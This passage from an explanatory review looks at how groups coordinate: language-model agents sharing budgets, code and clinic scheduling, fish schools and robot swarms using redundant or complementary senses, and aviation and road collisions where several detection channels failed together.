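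Messages mattered much more where there were no such notes. In a third experiment, agents shared a budget of computing time too small for all their users' jobs. The table shows the total value of the work they completed as a share of the best possible total. The coordinator is a single agent that serves all the users.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, no messages | 7% | 2% |
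| Separate agents with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |

The difference between the first two rows reflects how much the channel helps. The coordinator's further lead is harder to interpret because the coordinator both knows every user's request and makes every decision.

### Information that agents have but do not use

Pairs of coding agents often failed at the 652 programming tasks in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), even though they automatically saw each other's messages. Each agent had to add its own feature to the same program. Any message from its partner appeared in its next prompt, so it didn't have to check for one. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs.

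Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages. Messages clearly reduced conflicts in which both agents edited the same lines, but they made no significant difference to success. The agents used messages to agree on where each would work, which is easy to specify with line numbers, but they were less likely to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

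The team then reviewed 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner did not take this into account. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. Poor communication caused only 26% of the failures. Conflicting edits were less common when one agent sent a plan in its first turn (29.4% of pairs, compared with 51.5% otherwise), though this may be partly because more capable pairs are also more likely to plan.

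GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are old models by late-2026 standards, but Mediratta and colleagues found similar behaviour in the newer Opus 4.8. Some pairs agreed on a correct design, but each agent left the other to combine the code. Others followed the design but changed variable names or the order of lines, which stopped the two versions from merging. The agents could mostly do the programming itself. In 58% of the failures on competing edits, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets.

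At the clinic, it was even clearer that agents failed to act on what they knew. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several phone calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team missed such a patient's deadline, some agent had all the facts by the end. In 57%, the agent dealing with the patient had them by its last action. That agent often booked the patient for a later day because it was reluctant to move another patient's routine appointment.

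New instructions largely fixed this. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on relevant facts from any caller, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams then outperformed the coordinator, but it had not received these instructions. The agents therefore needed clearer guidance on how to use the information more than they needed another channel. Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, because in about half of its missed cases no single agent ever had all the facts.

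Groups can also fail to use information that would change everyone's mind. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and these together favoured the right one. The agents could discuss the choice before voting. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running on other models managed only 17–36%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. Anthropic notes that human groups have the same problem: they keep discussing what everyone already knows, and members either don't mention their own facts or don't insist on them once a consensus has formed.

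### Larger teams

Larger teams have more to observe, and it is less clear who should act on it. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator. The problem in these teams was that nobody was setting priorities. A leader did not help in the previous experiment, where the problem was unread messages.

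Khatua and colleagues increased the number of coding agents on 46 tasks and saw success fall from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds a feature that could fail. If features failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that adding agents also made coordination harder.

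Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Every team had a forum and a shared code repository, so agents had the same opportunities to observe one another whichever model they ran on, but they used these opportunities very differently. In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes into the game, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of accepted changes with a lot of work on shared files. All of the games were bad, whichever way the agents worked.

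A forum is more useful when agents can learn from each other without relying on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents share a forum while they searched 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that searched independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the 266 were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the areas that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

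Even when a team of agents works, it may not be worth the expense. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a lead agent hands out parts of a programming task, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort each. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. Vals AI suggests considering paying for more reasoning by a single agent instead. Only someone who controls the whole task has that option. When developers send their own agents into a shared codebase, or friends' assistants fill the same shopping cart, there are several agents whether or not that is efficient.

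## Do several senses make a group coordinate more reliably?

The language-model agents often had more than one way to learn about each other, such as messages and a shared calendar, but an extra channel helped only if they used it. For agents that move around in the physical world, a second channel is also useful as a backup in case the first stops working. For example, a ship's crew in thick fog may not be able to see another ship but can still hear its horn.

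Redundant channels carry the same information, so if one fails, another can replace it. Complementary channels carry different information or work under different conditions, so losing one removes something the others do not supply. Two channels can be redundant for one purpose and complementary for another. For example, a person can notice somebody entering a room by sight or hearing, but only by sight can they tell which way the newcomer is looking.

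### What a spare channel is worth

Suppose a robot's camera and radar each miss a neighbouring robot in 1% of encounters. If the two fail independently, both miss the neighbour in 1% of 1% of encounters, or 0.01%. In 10,000 encounters, the robot would miss 100 neighbours with one sensor and 1 with both.

But sensors on the same robot often fail together. A flat battery switches off both, and a collision may damage both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several channels at once. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. If each channel misses with probability p, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, then

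probability that both miss ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers single events that make both channels fail, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 0.01 and a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the robot misses a neighbour with probability 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 11 times in 10,000 encounters. Two sensors are still much better than one, but the calculation that assumed independence underestimated the miss rate by a factor of about 11.

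Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the first term, so a third channel with the same weakness hardly helps:

| Channels | All miss, if failures are independent | All miss, if a tenth have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

Reducing the overlap helps more. If only 1% of the failures have a common cause, two channels both miss in about 0.02% of encounters. This is one reason aircraft and road vehicles often combine sensors that work on different physical principles.

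The formula applies only if either channel is enough by itself. Suppose instead that the robot needs its camera to recognise a neighbour and its radar to measure how fast the neighbour is approaching. It then lacks information it needs whenever either sensor fails, which happens in 1.99% of encounters if the failures are independent. The robot can do more with both sensors than with one, but neither can replace the other.

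### Removing a fish's senses

Researchers can test whether two senses are redundant by disabling each in turn and seeing what the group can no longer do. Biologists have done this with schools of fish, which perceive their neighbours mainly through their eyes and their lateral line, a system of small organs on the head and body that detect moving water.

Larsson (2024), in *Schooling Fish from a New, Multimodal Sensory Perspective*, puts the lateral line's range at one to two body lengths. That is enough to detect the nearest neighbour in a school of cod or herring, which is typically about 0.7 body lengths away. Vision has a longer range and gives more detail, but it is slower. *The Lateral Line Facilitates Rapid Responses in Accelerating Fish Schools* (Peterson, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that fish can respond to water flow in less than 10 milliseconds, while responses to what they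 see generally take about 20 times as long.

In *A Blind Fish Can School* (1976), Pitcher, Partridge and Wardle covered the eyes of five saithe (pollock) and tested them with schools of 25 normal saithe in a ring-shaped tank. The blinded fish kept their places in the school throughout the experiment. They also responded to their neighbours' movements, though their reaction times differed from those of sighted fish. Five other fish with cut lateral lines could not school when their eyes were covered. So the lateral line can partly replace sight.

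Pitcher and colleagues thought it unlikely that a blind saithe could school in the wild, and said that the constraints of the tank had made the demonstration possible. Lafoux, Moscatelli and colleagues (2023), in *Illuminance-tuned collective motion in fish*, point out another limitation, which also applies to the experiments that Partridge and Pitcher published in 1980. In both studies, the researchers blinded only one fish at a time and put it into a normal school. Its neighbours could see it and make room for it, as sighted drones can for a blind teammate. They could also see each other, so they kept the school together whatever the blinded fish did.

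Lafoux and colleagues therefore turned off the light so that none of the fish in a group could see. They used an infrared camera to film six groups of about 50 rummy-nose tetras, small freshwater fish that normally form tight schools. Over an hour, the light twice rose from darkness to 900 lux and fell again.

In the dark, the fish spread throughout the tank and swam in unrelated directions. The average distance between any two fish was about 20 body lengths, compared with 8 in bright light. As the light increased, the fish always lined up first and then began to circle together. The team ran separate trials in constant light and ruled out that this change was simply due to time passing. An earlier study of smaller groups, *The sensory basis of schooling by intermittent swimming in the rummy-nose tetra* (2020), found that five tetras needed more than 1.5 lux to school, roughly the light of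 a candle just under a metre away.

The fish in the dark did not form a school, even though their lateral lines still worked and their nearest neighbours were on average about 1.7 body lengths away, within the range that Larsson gives. One blinded fish can thus follow a school that sighted fish hold together, but a group does not stay together when every fish in it is blinded.

### Unable to school or unwilling?

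Darkness might also change what fish are trying to do. For example, they may have less reason to stay together if predators can't see them. Researchers can separate the two explanations by studying the Mexican tetra, which has two forms. Surface fish live in rivers, can see and form schools. Cavefish, which evolved from surface fish several times in different caves, are blind and don't school. One possible explanation is that cavefish stopped schooling because they can't see each other.

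If so, surface fish in the dark should behave like cavefish. Patch, Paz and colleagues tested this in *Kinematic analysis of social interactions deconstructs the evolved loss of schooling behavior* (2022), using a round tank about 1.1 metres across. In the light, surface fish in groups of ten schooled strongly. Any two fish were within 15 cm (about three body lengths) of each other 75.5% of the time, and their headings differed by less than 45 degrees 81.5% of the time.

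In the dark, the surface fish no longer formed a school, but two fish within 10 cm of each other still tended to swim in the same direction. Pairs swam together briefly and drifted apart before others could join them. Cavefish from three caves showed no such tendency. When two cavefish came very close, they often turned sharply away, and fish from two of the caves also swam more slowly when the tank held more fish. The comparison used only four trials with surface fish in the dark and eleven with cavefish, but the difference in alignment was clear (p < 0.001).

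Patch and colleagues conclude that surface fish try to school in the dark but fail, while cavefish don't try. The loss of sight therefore can't fully explain why cavefish don't school. Earlier work on hybrids of the two forms supports this, since some hybrids respond to what they see but still don't school. Larsson suggests that cavefish may have stopped schooling because caves may have few predators, which would make schooling less useful.

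In the dark, surface fish appear to follow each other by feeling the water move. In *Social-like responses are inducible in asocial Mexican cavefish*, researchers used an antibiotic to damage the lateral lines, which sense water movement, of both surface fish and cavefish. Surface fish then spent less time close to each other in the dark, but cavefish with similar damage showed no detectable change. A working sense doesn't help a group coordinate if its members don't respond to what they perceive.

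These results also suggest that the two senses depend on each other. Sight lets a fish return to a neighbour that has moved away. Without it, two fish can drift beyond the range of their lateral lines and then cannot find each other again. A fish that loses one sense can therefore soon lose the use of the other, even if that sense is undamaged. An experimenter who tested each sense on a fish held next to its neighbour would miss this effect.

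Larsson cites evidence that some weakly electric fish use electric signals to stay together in muddy water and when migrating at night. In these fish, vision and the electric sense complement each other because each works in conditions where the other may not.

### Faster reactions in a school that can see

Disabling the lateral line does much less obvious harm to fish that can see. Peterson and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with rummy-nose tetras, disabling it increased the distance between nearest neighbours by about 15% and reduced the school's alignment by a similar amount. The researchers suspected that averaging these measurements over time had concealed a difference in how quickly the fish reacted, so the small effects may not mean that the lateral line is mostly a backup for vision.

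They therefore analysed recordings of six schools of 60 tetras, filmed in a lit, round arena about a metre across. Three of the schools had intact lateral lines. The fish in the other three had received neomycin, an antibiotic that damages the lateral line's sensory cells. (It can also damage the inner ear, but the treated fish kept their balance and didn't swim erratically.)

Rummy-nose tetras swim in bursts, and the whole school repeatedly speeds up and slows down. For each of these periods, the researchers compared the speed records of every pair of fish by shifting one record in time until it best matched the other. They measured the delay between the two fish by the size of this shift, regardless of which fish had changed speed first.

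They also calculated the mutual information between each pair, which is the amount that one fish's speed and heading reveal about the other's. For example, it is zero if the two move independently. The researchers drew a link between two fish whenever this number was above 2.11 bits. The links formed a network, whose efficiency they calculated as

E = the average, over all pairs of fish, of 1/d

where d is the smallest number of links that connect the two fish. A pair with no connection counts as 0. E would be 1 if every fish had a link to every other, and it was about 0.33 in the intact schools, as it would be if every pair were three links apart.

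| Measure | While speeding up | While slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay between two fish | 0.175 s in intact schools, 0.262 s in treated ones | No significant difference |
| Mutual information | Lower in treated schools | No significant difference |
| Network efficiency | 7% lower in treated schools | 6% lower in treated schools |
| How unevenly links are spread among the fish | More uneven in treated schools | More uneven in treated schools |
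| Number of links per fish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The difference in delay is 0.087 seconds. At the schools' average speed of 2.88 body lengths per second, a fish covers a quarter of its length in that time, a noticeable distance for animals that swim so close together. Peterson and colleagues think the network was less even in the treated schools because fish that rely on sight lose track of neighbours hidden behind others. In their earlier experiments, with schools of 15 to 60 fish, the lateral line had also mattered most in the largest schools.

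A simulation suggests why feeling the water helps fish speed up together but not slow down together. The researchers used the recorded positions of the intact schools to simulate the water flowing past each fish. While a school was speeding up, a fish's speed changed on average 0.38 seconds after the flow around it did, so the fish could have been responding to the flow. While a school was slowing down, the fish's speed changed 0.28 seconds before the flow, so the flow seems to result from the fish's own movement and gives it little information about its neighbours. The simulation is only approximate because the recordings were too coarse to show the fish's tails, so the researchers assumed that every fish beat its tail at a rate measured in another experiment.

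Peterson and colleagues conclude that the lateral line is a fast channel in its own right rather than redundant with vision. Their results fit this conclusion for timing, because the treated fish could see and still reacted more slowly. The experiments with blinded saithe don't contradict it, because they tested whether a fish could keep its place in a school at all, and for that task the lateral line substituted for vision.

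The data give weaker support to the researchers' claim that the lateral line matters most when the demands on the group are greatest. They predicted it would speed up responses during strong accelerations, but when they analysed strong and gentle accelerations separately, the difference in delay was statistically significant only for the gentle ones. The biologists Gray and Denton, whose work Larsson summarises, would have expected the opposite. They argued that slow movements produce only small pressure waves, which gives vision the advantage, and that the lateral line and inner ear become more useful as movements get faster. The lateral line may still help during strong accelerations, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

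The experiment also had a small sample. It used 360 fish, but fish in the same school influence each other, so it compares three schools with three others. Six schools can be divided into treated and untreated groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if the neomycin had no effect, the three treated schools would be the three slowest in one experiment out of 20. The P value for the delay (0.025) is below 1 in 20, so it depends on the assumptions of the statistical model as well as on the data. The flow simulation makes the explanation more plausible, but researchers would need to test more schools to be confident about the size of the effect.

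### Two cues from one camera

Robot designers can choose which sensors to install, and they can also get more information from a sensor they already have. In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) simulated swarms of box-shaped robots modelled on young locusts. Each robot tries to keep a fixed distance from the neighbours it sees, and if all of them do this well, the swarm ends up moving in one direction. The robots' cameras show a neighbour's direction but not its distance, so a robot has to work out the distance from how large the neighbour looks.

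Apparent width is a poor guide, because a distant robot seen from the side can look as wide as a nearby one seen from the end. Height is better, since it doesn't depend on which way the neighbour is facing. If a robot knows how tall its neighbours are, it can calculate

distance = ½ × height × cot(½ × vertical angle that the neighbour fills)

Suppose a neighbour is 4 cm tall and its height fills an angle of 22.6 degrees. The formula gives a distance of 10 cm. But this is the distance to the side facing the camera, and the robots steer by the distance to each other's centres. The observing robot therefore also calculates the width of the visible side. If that width matches the neighbour's short end, the centre is half the neighbour's length farther away. For a neighbour 8 cm long, the distance to the centre is 14 cm, which is 4 cm more than the estimate from height alone.

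Shefi and colleagues ran 50 simulations of each method with 40 robots. When the robots used both height and width, the swarm became almost as well aligned as one whose robots always knew the exact distances. With height alone, it was less well aligned. The two cues are complementary because width provides a correction that height can't.

The two cues provide little protection against failure, however, because both come from the same camera. A dirty lens or a neighbour blocking the view can remove both at once. In the beta-factor model, the share of failures with a common cause is close to 1, so the second cue is no substitute for a second sensor. Both cues also depend on knowing the neighbour's true size, so a robot that is 5% taller than expected looks 5% closer than it is.

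### Robots that stop to look

Shefi and colleagues also found a way for robots to cope when a neighbour breaks down. A stuck robot can hold up a whole swarm, because its neighbours keep trying to stay near it and other robots keep trying to stay near them. To ignore it, they have to detect that it is stuck, which is hard for a moving robot because everything in its camera image is moving too. The moving robot can't reliably subtract its own movement, since its wheels may slip or another robot may push it.

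The remedy comes from young locusts, which alternate between walking and stopping. Each simulated robot also pauses from time to time. While it stands still, any neighbour that appears to move really is moving, and one that never moves may be stuck. The robot still has only one camera, but pausing gives it information that it couldn't get while driving.

Pausing also leads to mistakes, because two healthy robots that pause at the same time may each conclude that the other is stuck. When robots kept away from every robot they suspected of being stuck, the swarm broke into groups that moved off in different directions. It worked better for each robot to choose at random at every step, with even odds, whether to treat a suspect as stuck.

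When 10% or 20% of the robots were stuck, swarms of 25, 40 and 60 robots that followed this rule stayed better aligned than swarms that never paused. The rule slows a swarm even when no robots are faulty, because some are always standing still. A test on real robots might expose another weakness, because a real camera image is never perfectly still. In most of the simulations, a robot counted as stuck only if it appeared completely motionless, and the simulated cameras had no pixel errors.

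### Losing vision or radio across a whole swarm

In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) built a swarm of flying and ground robots with separate sensing and radio channels. The robots organise themselves into a hierarchy. Each one reports what it senses to the robot above it and passes movement instructions to those below. A "brain" robot at the top coordinates the swarm, and any robot can take over as the brain if the current one fails.

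The robots use cameras to measure where their neighbours are and radio to exchange reports and instructions, so each channel provides information the other doesn't. Two robots may communicate by radio only if at least one of them can see the other. A swarm that loses its vision therefore loses radio contact too, but it can still see if only the radio fails.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a swarm of 65 robots in which all the robots lost either vision or radio for 0.5, 1 or 30 seconds. They ran 50 trials for each combination of failure and duration. In every trial, the swarm rebuilt its hierarchy and continued its mission, leaving at most three robots behind. After the failure, the robots strayed less than 0.7 metres farther from their intended positions than before, then returned to them.

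This is good evidence that the design can recover from a short interruption, at least in simulation. But the failed channel always came back, so the trials don't show that the swarm could have finished its mission without it, or that the other channel could have replaced it. The blinded saithe showed a different kind of reliability, because they kept their places while their eyes remained covered.

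Zhu and colleagues also tested up to 12 real flying and ground robots at a time, which completed missions such as crossing a field of obstacles and finding a missing robot. But the only failures they tested on real robots were permanent breakdowns of individual machines, which they triggered by remote control. When the brain or another robot high in the hierarchy failed, a different robot took its place. In five further trials, the team shut down one or more robots without replacing them. If only ground robots failed, the rest stayed connected and finished the mission. If a flying robot failed, some of the ground robots below it in the hierarchy lost contact with the swarm, although their own cameras and radios still worked.

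## Does having several ways to detect other vehicles prevent collisions?

Like Zhu and colleagues' ground robots, pilots can lose track of others even when their own equipment works, because most ways to detect another aircraft depend on equipment on that aircraft or a controller on the ground. These failures are best documented in aviation, where investigators usually recover recordings from both cockpits after a collision and publish what each crew knew, second by second.

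### How aircraft detect each other

Aviation added its ways of detecting other aircraft one at a time. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of a 2002 collision, describes how growing traffic led to more midair collisions and, in the 1950s, to radar-based control. Radar made collisions rarer but did not eliminate them, so engineers developed a collision-avoidance computer, TCAS, in the 1980s. Position broadcasts, known as ADS-B, came later.

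Several of these layers rely on the transponder, a radio that sends an identity code and an altitude in reply to signals from radar stations and other aircraft.

| Layer | How it works | What it needs from the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Looking out | Pilots search the sky and steer clear of what they see | A visible shape or lights |
| Controller with radar | A controller watches the traffic on a screen and gives instructions by radio | A transponder, for identity and altitude, and a crew that hears the radio |
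| ADS-B | Each aircraft broadcasts its position ("ADS-B Out"), and others with a receiver ("ADS-B In") can display it | A working transmitter |
| TCAS | A computer questions nearby transponders and calculates whether a collision is likely | A transponder that reports altitude, and a TCAS of its own if the two are to coordinate |

TCAS has two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory announces "traffic, traffic" and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory commands the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

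The ways of detecting other aircraft are only partly independent. Many aircraft also use the transponder to broadcast ADS-B, so one faulty transponder can weaken every method except pilots looking out of the window.

Looking out needs the least equipment, but people are poor at it. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Jennifer Homendy (2026), head of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites research in which airplane pilots spent only 30–35% of their time scanning outside. An aircraft on a collision course is especially hard to notice because it barely moves across the windscreen. According to one model based on test flights, if two aircraft approach each other in daylight at a closing speed of 120 knots, the chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact, when they are about 740 metres apart.

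### Überlingen: two channels that disagreed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich, and both had a working TCAS. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, gives the sequence:

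| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic advisory | TCAS traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS command to climb, just as the pilots start to descend | TCAS command to descend |
| 34 | | The pilots start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS command to descend faster |
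| 13 | | The crew tell the controller about their TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS command to climb faster | |

The Tupolev's crew knew about the Boeing and had been discussing its position on their TCAS display for well over a minute before the first warning. When the TCAS command to climb came, the copilot pointed it out, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told them the Boeing was on their right, although it was on their left.

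The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either channel would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS had issued opposite commands, as designed. The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so if its crew had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below.

According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS command. The BFU also blamed the international and national regulations, manufacturers' instructions and airlines' procedures for TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the air navigation company, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

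Pilots from several European airlines told the aviation journalist David Learmount that they would probably have trusted the controller, as the Tupolev's crew did, even though they knew their procedures required them to follow TCAS instead. Russian authorities confirmed that Russian pilots were to put the controller first. The BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, explained that TCAS works only if crews always follow its commands, even when a controller tells them to do something else.

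It makes sense to give TCAS priority over the controller because TCAS sends matched commands to both crews at once, while a controller has to speak to each crew in turn. At Überlingen, the controller's first instruction to descend took nearly eight seconds to say. A controller also cannot account for a TCAS command until told about it, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before impact.

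### Washington: several layers that failed together

By 2025, the American airline PSA was training its pilots to obey a TCAS command even if it contradicted the controller. On 29 January that year, one of its jets, flying as American Airlines flight 5342, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. This time TCAS never issued a command, so there was no conflict between it and the controller.

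The jet was about to land, and the helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River, beneath the approach to the runway. The route's maximum altitude was 200 feet, and a helicopter at that height over the eastern shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below a landing airplane. The two aircraft collided at 278 feet, and the helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low.

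The table combines the timings from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) with the explanations from the analysis that Homendy gave to Congress.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, and they said they had it in sight | They had probably picked out a different airplane |
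| 26 | A conflict alert went off in the tower | The controller was talking to another helicopter, and most such alerts are false alarms |
| 20 | The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet | He didn't say where it was |
| 19 | TCAS on the jet announced "traffic, traffic" | It gave no command to climb |
| 17 | The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet | A helicopter pilot was pressing the transmit switch, which blocked the key words |
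| 1 | The jet's crew saw the helicopter and pulled up | It was too late |

The helicopter crew could see several airplanes approaching from the south, but only as points of light close together. Because of radio interference, they did not hear the word "circling", which would have indicated that the jet would turn towards a different runway and cross their path. Only 5–7% of northbound arrivals had used that runway in the previous year. The instructor was responsible for watching the traffic, but in the last 30 seconds the jet was too far to the left for him to see through his night vision goggles when looking straight ahead.

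The jet's crew had little chance of spotting the helicopter either. The helicopter's lights blended into the city's until about 10 seconds before impact, and both pilots were busy with the landing. They had a TCAS traffic advisory, but under PSA's procedures crews were not to manoeuvre on an advisory alone. TCAS issues no commands below 900 feet during a descent, and the jet was at about 450 feet. The designers of TCAS set this limit because aircraft often pass close to each other near airports, and frequent false commands would themselves be dangerous.

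The helicopter crew's mistaken sighting of the jet weakened several safeguards at once. Without that sighting, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Once the helicopter crew said they had the jet in sight and asked for "visual separation", they became responsible for avoiding it, and the controller turned to other traffic. The jet's crew could hear the controller's side of the conversation but not the helicopter crew's, which was on a different frequency. What they could hear may have reassured them too, though the NTSB could not establish whether they were listening. In reliability terms, this was a common-cause failure that resulted from a false belief rather than a broken part.

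The same practice had worked many times before. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Each uneventful pass gave controllers another reason to expect that helicopter crews would keep clear of airplanes.

### What an ADS-B receiver would have shown

The jet had no ADS-B receiver. The NTSB simulated one that announces where the other aircraft is, and found that it would have warned the crew twice. The first warning, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", would have come 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the TCAS advisory. The second would have come 35 seconds before the collision, 16 seconds earlier than the advisory. The pilots would have known where to look without first checking a display.

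The helicopter crew did carry tablets that could display the jet, and in another simulation the tablet's app produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the tablets were probably strapped to the pilots' thighs, and Army pilots told investigators that they didn't usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes. The helmets had no connection for the tablet's sound, and the helicopter was too noisy for the crew to hear it without one. As with the unread messages in Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, no one who could act on the information noticed it, even though it had arrived.

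The helicopter also wasn't broadcasting its position over ADS-B. Regulations exempted the flight because the military considered its route sensitive. The crew still appear to have switched the transponder to the mode that should have started the broadcast about eight minutes before the accident, but incorrect settings prevented it. Investigators found no record of ADS-B broadcasts from this helicopter since the Army had installed the transponder in April 2023. The fault had probably gone unnoticed for almost two years, because the transponder still answered radar and nothing else seemed wrong.

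The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision, because the tower could see the helicopter on radar and the jet could not have received the broadcast. A missing broadcast would matter more to a jet with a receiver, which would have to get the helicopter's position from another source, such as the ground stations that relay radar positions to suitably equipped aircraft in parts of the United States.

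These simulations don't show how the crews would have responded to the alerts. They might still have collided, as the Tupolev's crew did with the Boeing after following it on their display. A command is more decisive than a warning, so the NTSB also simulated ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. On the jet, the standard version would have given a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no command, because it has the same altitude limits as TCAS. When investigators changed it to allow commands down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. A version for helicopters, still in development, reduced the risk by more than half with its limits unchanged.

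These reductions depend on crews following the commands, and they come from a single scenario. Lower limits could also cause more false alarms during ordinary landings, so the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether they are feasible before requiring them.

### The rules since the Washington collision

The FAA closed the section of the helicopter route near the airport in March 2025. A year later, it temporarily barred controllers from relying on visual separation when a helicopter crosses the path of arriving or departing aircraft in busy airspace. The FAA's *Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026) makes this ban permanent from 24 December 2026. Controllers must therefore keep the minimum distance at such crossings even if a crew reports, perhaps mistakenly, that it sees the other aircraft. The FAA calls the temporary ban effective but gives no figures.

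The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own version, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. Congressional leaders announced a compromise on 7 December 2026, but neither chamber had yet voted on it (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The compromise would require aircraft that must already broadcast ADS-B to receive it as well by the end of 2031. It would also bar military aircraft from using the sensitive-mission exemption on routine or proficiency flights, with an exception for special mission aircraft.

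The compromise also requires larger aircraft to have integrated receivers. Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the main US pilots' union had asked for receivers built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts, rather than portable devices. The unwatched tablets on the Black Hawk support the union's position.

The Coast Guard argues that the FAA's changes around Washington have increased the risk of helicopter collisions, while the FAA replies that the data do not support this (Daleo, 2026, *FAA, Coast Guard Disagree on D.C. Airspace Safety*). AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported in November that safety gaps remained, including an unresolved conflict over the altitudes of helicopter routes.

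### Cars and the view behind a parked van

Road traffic has no controllers who watch every vehicle, and most road users do not broadcast their position. An automated car therefore relies mainly on its own sensors, often cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras can read signs and brake lights but work poorly in glare and darkness. Radar measures speed directly and works well in fog, but gives a coarser picture. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure shapes and distances accurately, though heavy rain or fog can degrade it.

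This mixture protects a car against many failures of a single sensor, but all three generally need a clear line of sight, so a parked van can hide a cyclist from all of them at once.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 7 + 14 = 21 metres

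If a cyclist comes out from behind the van when the car is 15 metres away, the car is still going about 32 km/h when it reaches her. A warning one second earlier would give the car another 14 metres, enough to stop. Slowing to 40 km/h before reaching the van would also prevent the collision, without any extra way to detect her, because the car could then stop in just over 14 metres.

### Sharing what other vehicles see

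The warning could come from another vehicle. In the simplest system, each vehicle broadcasts its own position, much like ADS-B, but this reveals only vehicles that have a transmitter. In cooperative perception, vehicles also share what their sensors detect, so a car coming the other way could report the cyclist even if she carries no equipment.

Sharing detections between vehicles makes a large difference when few vehicles are equipped to do it. Suppose our car has a receiver, and five other vehicles have a clear view of whatever is behind the van. If a share p of vehicles is equipped, a hidden vehicle broadcasts its own presence with probability p, while at least one of the five reports it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5.

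| Share of vehicles equipped | Hidden vehicle broadcasts its position | At least one of five others reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

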